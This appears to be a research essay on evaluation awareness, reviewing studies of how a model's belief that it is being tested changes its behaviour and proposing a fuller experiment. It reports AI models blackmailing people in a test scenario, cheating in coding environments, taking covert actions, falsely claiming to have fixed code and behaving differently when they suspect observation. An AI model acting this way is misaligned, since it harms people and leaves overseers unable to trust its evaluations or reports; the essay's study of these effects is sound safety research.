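The difference of almost 49 points is correlational, because the model reached its own conclusion in each run about whether the situation was real. All 500 runs used the same scenario, which rules out differences between scenarios, but differences in the model's reasoning could still explain the result. A cautious line of reasoning might lead the model both to suspect a test and to reject blackmail. A model already leaning towards blackmail might describe the situation as real to justify it. Anthropic warns that the stated reasoning may not reflect what produced the action.

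Sorting is even less reliable when researchers pool many scenarios. An artificial scenario may have more extreme stakes, cruder temptations or fewer reasonable alternatives than a realistic one. If a model refused to blackmail someone because the plot is extreme, and separately remarked that the plot looks invented, its suspicion would predict good behaviour without causing it.

Comparing runs with and without the notice provides some experimental evidence. The rates in the table imply that blackmail occurred in 16 to 30 percent of runs with the notice, depending on what happened in the runs with no conclusion. Without the notice, Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail in 86 or 96 percent of runs, depending on the version of the scenario. Raising the possibility of a test may have caused much of this difference. To check, researchers would need a placebo notice that asked the model to consider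 an unrelated question before proceeding.

### Varying the belief through the prompt

A randomized cue changes only the evidence about testing and leaves the scenario the same. Any later difference in behaviour must come from the cue, although the cue may not work by changing the model's belief that it is being evaluated.

Fan and colleagues gave models the same harmful requests in eight conditions. One described the evaluation in full, another gave the model a memory of its recent test records, and a third added a false statement that no evaluation was taking place. Each cell below shows the percentage of safe answers, followed by the percentage of runs in which the reasoning mentioned a test.

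| Model | No cue | Full description | Memory of tests | Same memory, with a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 9 / 12 | 40 / 43 | 58 / 60 | 20 / 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55 / 3 | 100 / 94 | 93 / 55 | 74 / 11 |
| Mistral-Large | 3 / 0 | 78 / 74 | 92 / 97 | 72 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 / 6 | 34 / 80 | 7 / 92 | 2 / 7 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that recognizing a test generally leads to safer behaviour. Their data allow a stricter check, because two treatments changed the same belief. For QwQ-32B, the full description raised both safe answers and recognition by 31 points, a belief effect of 1.0. The denial lowered safe answers by 38 points and recognition by 39, an effect of 0.97. DeepSeek-V3's two effects, 0.49 and 0.43, are also close. We would expect this similarity in each model if the belief drove the behaviour.

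The other two models fail this check. Mistral-Large's effects are 1.01 and 0.22, and DeepSeek-R1's are 0.45 and 0.06. Either at least one treatment affected their answers other than through the belief, or their reasoning is a poor measure of the belief. The full description told models that the test was about safety, which could work as an instruction to refuse. The memory held records of the model's own recent behaviour, so a model that had refused once might have copied its refusal.

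In one condition, which comes close to a placebo, Fan and colleagues gave the models general background on safety evaluations without telling them that one was under way. This changed the rate of safe answers by no more than 9 points in any model. The study's main weakness is that they measured a model's belief that it was being evaluated from the same reasoning that led to its answer.

A model's behaviour may depend more on what it believes a test measures than on whether it believes it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when tested. Telling the model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective raised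 success rates substantially, and telling it an incorrect one lowered them substantially. But naming the correct objective also tells the model what good behaviour is, so some of the improvement may come from following a hint.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, in a coding environment designed to tempt models to cheat. Adding a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced the model's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work tentative, and the comparison does not measure whether either model believed the sentence. Because the sentence also hints at what the benchmark measures, the result may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a bare statement has little effect.

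### Varying the belief by editing the model

Editing a model can change its belief that it is being evaluated without adding text to the prompt. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) edited the weights of three open models to strengthen or weaken their awareness of being tested. On a set of harmful requests, QwQ-32B's reasoning mentioned a test in 22.9 percent of cases before editing, 54.7 percent after the edit to strengthen awareness, and none after the edit to weaken it.

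They measured behaviour on 150 other tasks, which asked the model to use a software tool for something harmful, such as forging a transcript from a real university. The table gives the percentage of tasks the model carried out.

| Model | Unedited | Edited towards unawareness | Edited towards awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2 | 28.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1 | 41.8 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0 | 9.4 | 27.5 |

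Two of the models did more harm when the edit made them more aware of a test, perhaps because they treated the task as having no consequences. Qwen3-32B did the most harm when the edit made it less aware. A conventional safety test could therefore make Qwen3-32B look safer than it is and the other two look more dangerous than they are.

The study measures belief separately from behaviour, but on different tasks, so it cannot show how much the belief changed on the tasks used to measure behaviour. It also reports no random edit of the same size as a control. Abdelnabi and Salem allowed a range of strengths five times as wide for the edit towards unawareness as for the edit towards awareness, so comparing the two edits would not cancel out general damage to the model. Some of Qwen3-32B's extra compliance may come from weakened refusals instead of a changed belief.

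Abdelnabi and Salem also replaced the real university with "Test University". The unedited QwQ-32B then carried out 69.7 percent of tasks, compared with 36.2 percent for real universities. This is a poor test of the belief's effect, because the fake name changes how harmful the task is as well as what the model believes. A forged transcript from a university that doesn't exist does less harm even if the request is genuine.

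Anthropic has run similar edits on its own models, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers their effects in scenarios designed to tempt the model and in longer simulated conversations. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, suppressing the relevant activations made the model mention tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehave more. In a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, adding or removing thoughts about being tested in models' written reasoning changed how often the models took covert actions.

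The effect can be modest. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than its predecessors did, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic measured awareness in the more recent Claude Mythos 5.2 but gave almost no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour. An experiment with randomized cues could provide that estimate.

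### Why "this is real" can backfire

Ordinary users rarely tell a model that their request is real, so the statement can be evidence of a test. Suppose a model puts the chance of a test at 40 percent, then reads "this is a real deployment". If that sentence appears in 10 percent of tests but only 1 percent of real conversations, the likelihood ratio is 10. The odds of a test rise from 2/3 to 20/3, a probability of about 87 percent. A researcher who assumed that the model believed the statement would attribute any change in its behavior to a weaker belief that it was being tested, when that belief had become stronger.

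Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* that telling models they are deployed often only partly convinces them. When asked, models that had been told this still classified the situation as an evaluation 15 to 55 percent of the time, depending on the model and the prompt's writing style. Text written in the style of an AI researcher raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with ordinary writing. The rate was also 9 to 31 points higher for versions of models that reasoned first than for versions that did not.

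Baek and colleagues suggest that some models misbehave in tests because they try to give researchers an interesting result. If so, a model told that nobody is testing it might misbehave because it has guessed what the researchers hope to see. With this demand effect, the model would look the same as one that behaves well in tests but not in real use.

Researchers can check whether the statement worked by asking the model, in a separate copy of the context, how likely it is that it is being tested, and comparing its answers with and without the statement. If the probability is 40 percent without the statement and 45 percent with it, the treatment has failed, regardless of how the model behaved. A less direct cue than a statement is probably better. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that, for GPT-5.2, simulations of real use produced rates of evaluation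 awareness much closer to those in real use than traditional tests did.

### A fuller version of the experiment

None of these studies combines a randomized cue, a separate measure of the belief on the same tasks, a choice and a full placebo.

| Study | How researchers varied the belief | How they measured it | Choice | Comparison text or edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, blackmail runs | They sorted runs afterwards | In the response that contained the choice | Blackmail | None |
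| Fan and colleagues | Prompt, with the same requests in each condition | In the reasoning behind the choice | Safe answers | Background text, close to a placebo |
| Hsu and Arnesen | Prompt | From the objectives models stated | Success in safety tests | An incorrect objective, as an active control |
| peralice | One added line | No measure in the comparison | Cheating | No added line |
| Abdelnabi and Salem | Edited weights | On different tasks | Harmful tool use | The opposite edit |
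| Baek and colleagues | Prompt and writing style | By a direct question | None in this experiment | No statement |

A fuller version could use a common form of dishonesty, such as a coding agent falsely claiming to have fixed a program.

1. Collect 100 coding tasks that the model usually fails, so that an honest report would admit failure.
2. Add a short note to the project files saying that someone copied them for a benchmark, for a new server or, as a placebo, on a Tuesday. Write at least 20 versions of each note, and run every task with all three kinds.
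3. Save the context just before the final report and make two copies. In one, ask for the probability that the task is a test. In the other, let the model write its report.
4. Ask the same question about a sample of real conversations, to find out how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use.
5. In further runs, say that the benchmark measures speed or honesty, to separate the belief that there is a test from beliefs about its purpose.

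Suppose the model's stated probability that it is being tested averages 70 percent after the benchmark note and 30 percent after the server note, and it makes false claims in 6 percent and 18 percent of runs, respectively. The belief effect is (6 − 18) / (70 − 30), or −0.3 percentage points per point of belief. If the stated probability averages 10 percent in real use, linear extrapolation gives a false claim rate of 24 percent on similar tasks. A safety test in which the stated probability averaged 70 percent would have found a rate of 6 percent.

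That prediction extrapolates beyond the range of beliefs the experiment produced, and the relationship between belief and choice could be much steeper below 30 percent. Cues that bring the stated probability closer to 10 percent would make the estimate more reliable. If the model hides its suspicion that it is being tested, the estimated effect of belief will be wrong, but the 12-point difference in false claims will still show that a cue about testing changes how honestly the model reports its work.
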